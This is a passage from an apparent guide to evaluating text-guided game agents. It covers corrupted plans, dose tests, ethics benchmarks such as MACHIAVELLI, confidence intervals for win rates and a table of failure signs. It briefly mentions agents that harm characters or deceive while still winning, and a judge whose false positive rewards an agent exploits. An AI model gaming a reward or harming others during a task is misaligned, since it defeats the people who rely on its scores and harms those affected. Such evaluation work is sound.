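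The results depended heavily on which part of the program was replaced with random actions. When it was picking up the key, the program still earned about 0.88 by itself, and the agent approached 0.9 within about 500,000 steps. When it was finding the box, the program earned only about 0.2, and the agent needed almost all of the two-million-step run to catch up. The worst pair to replace was finding the door and finding the box, which left the agent at around 0.6. An agent with no help stayed near zero, so even badly damaged guidance was better than none in this puzzle.

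That isn't always true. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a study of agents that fix software, found that agents did worse with a bad, incomplete plan than with no plan. The evidence on missing and added steps is also mixed. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) gave GPT-4o corrupted records of earlier household tasks. Adding 30% unrelated steps hurt performance substantially. Removing all the navigation steps also hurt it, but removing a random 20% of steps did little harm. Household records probably contain a lot of repetition, whereas if a Crafter plan leaves out the wooden pickaxe, the agent can't infer it from the other steps.

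The *Civilization II* experiment varied how much of the text was missing instead of how much was wrong. The player's win rate rose roughly in line with the share of the manual's sentences it received.

No one appears to have published a dose test for stories written by a language model. Story Shaping would suit one, because a tester could replace a known share of a story's triples and train a new agent at each dose. The tester would need to plot winning and manner of play separately, since an agent could keep winning while no longer acting like the character at all.

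### Look at conduct that the score ignores

An agent told to reach the village could do so but attack someone on the way. The attack might not appear in its win rate or a list of its achievements.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled actions in 25 text adventures as good or bad, with a degree of severity, and noted whether each affected the player or someone else. These labels were separate from the game's score. Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, which covers 134 choose-your-own-adventure games and uses a language model to label harms such as deception. They found some tension between earning reward and behaving ethically.

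More recently, the Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) tests language models on 25 Infocom adventures from the 1980s. These games can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions, and the models play without external tools. The benchmark mainly tests long reasoning and exploration, and progress through a game does not indicate how a player treats its characters.

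A tester can list unwanted events before the test, such as killing a villager or cutting down a marked tree, and have a program log them as the trained agent plays. The tester should adjust the counts for opportunity, since an agent that survives longer will meet more villagers. Logging the same events for an agent trained without the text also helps show whether the text made conduct better or worse. If a language model labels the events, people need to check a sample of its labels.

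### Play enough test games

Suppose an agent wins 19 of 20 test games. Its observed win rate is 95%, but luck could have raised or lowered it. An agent with a true rate of 75.1% would win at least 19 games about 2.5% of the time:

20 × 0.751¹⁹ × 0.249 + 0.751²⁰ ≈ 0.025

If an agent wins 19 of 20 games, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 75% to 99.87%. The upper limit is 99.87% because an agent with that true rate would lose at least one game in 20 about 2.5% of the time (1 − 0.9987²⁰). A rival that wins 16 of 20 has an interval from about 56% to 94%, so 20 games can't establish which agent is better. With 190 wins in 200 games, the first agent's interval would narrow to between about 91% and 98%.

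Comparing two agents is more informative when they are tested in the same worlds. *Alpha* (2026) ran a scripted robot controller and a language-model agent through the same 75 episodes. The controller succeeded in 48 and the language-model agent in 33. The two had the same result in 60 episodes. In the other 15, the researchers corrupted the planner's output, and the controller always succeeded while the language-model agent never did.

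These intervals describe one trained agent. Another training run with the same text could produce a very different agent, so testers have to train several agents to judge the method.

### Signs and likely causes

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Training reward rises, but the independent score does not | The judge gives false positive rewards |
| The agent does equally well with shuffled text or none | The agent ignores the text, or the scene reveals the task |
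| Success is high until the tester forbids extra achievements | The agent has one routine for everything, or doesn't know when to stop |
| Rewording lowers success | The agent learned particular phrases, or the writer model's plans changed |
| The agent pursues the old object after the instruction changes | The agent learned to link the scene to an action |
| Familiar goals succeed separately but fail in new combinations | The agent learned whole instructions instead of their parts |
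| One missing step stops all progress | Later steps depend on it, and nothing else leads the agent to it |
| Flawed text does worse than no text | The agent follows the text even when the game contradicts it |
| Training runs differ widely | Success depends on a lucky early discovery |
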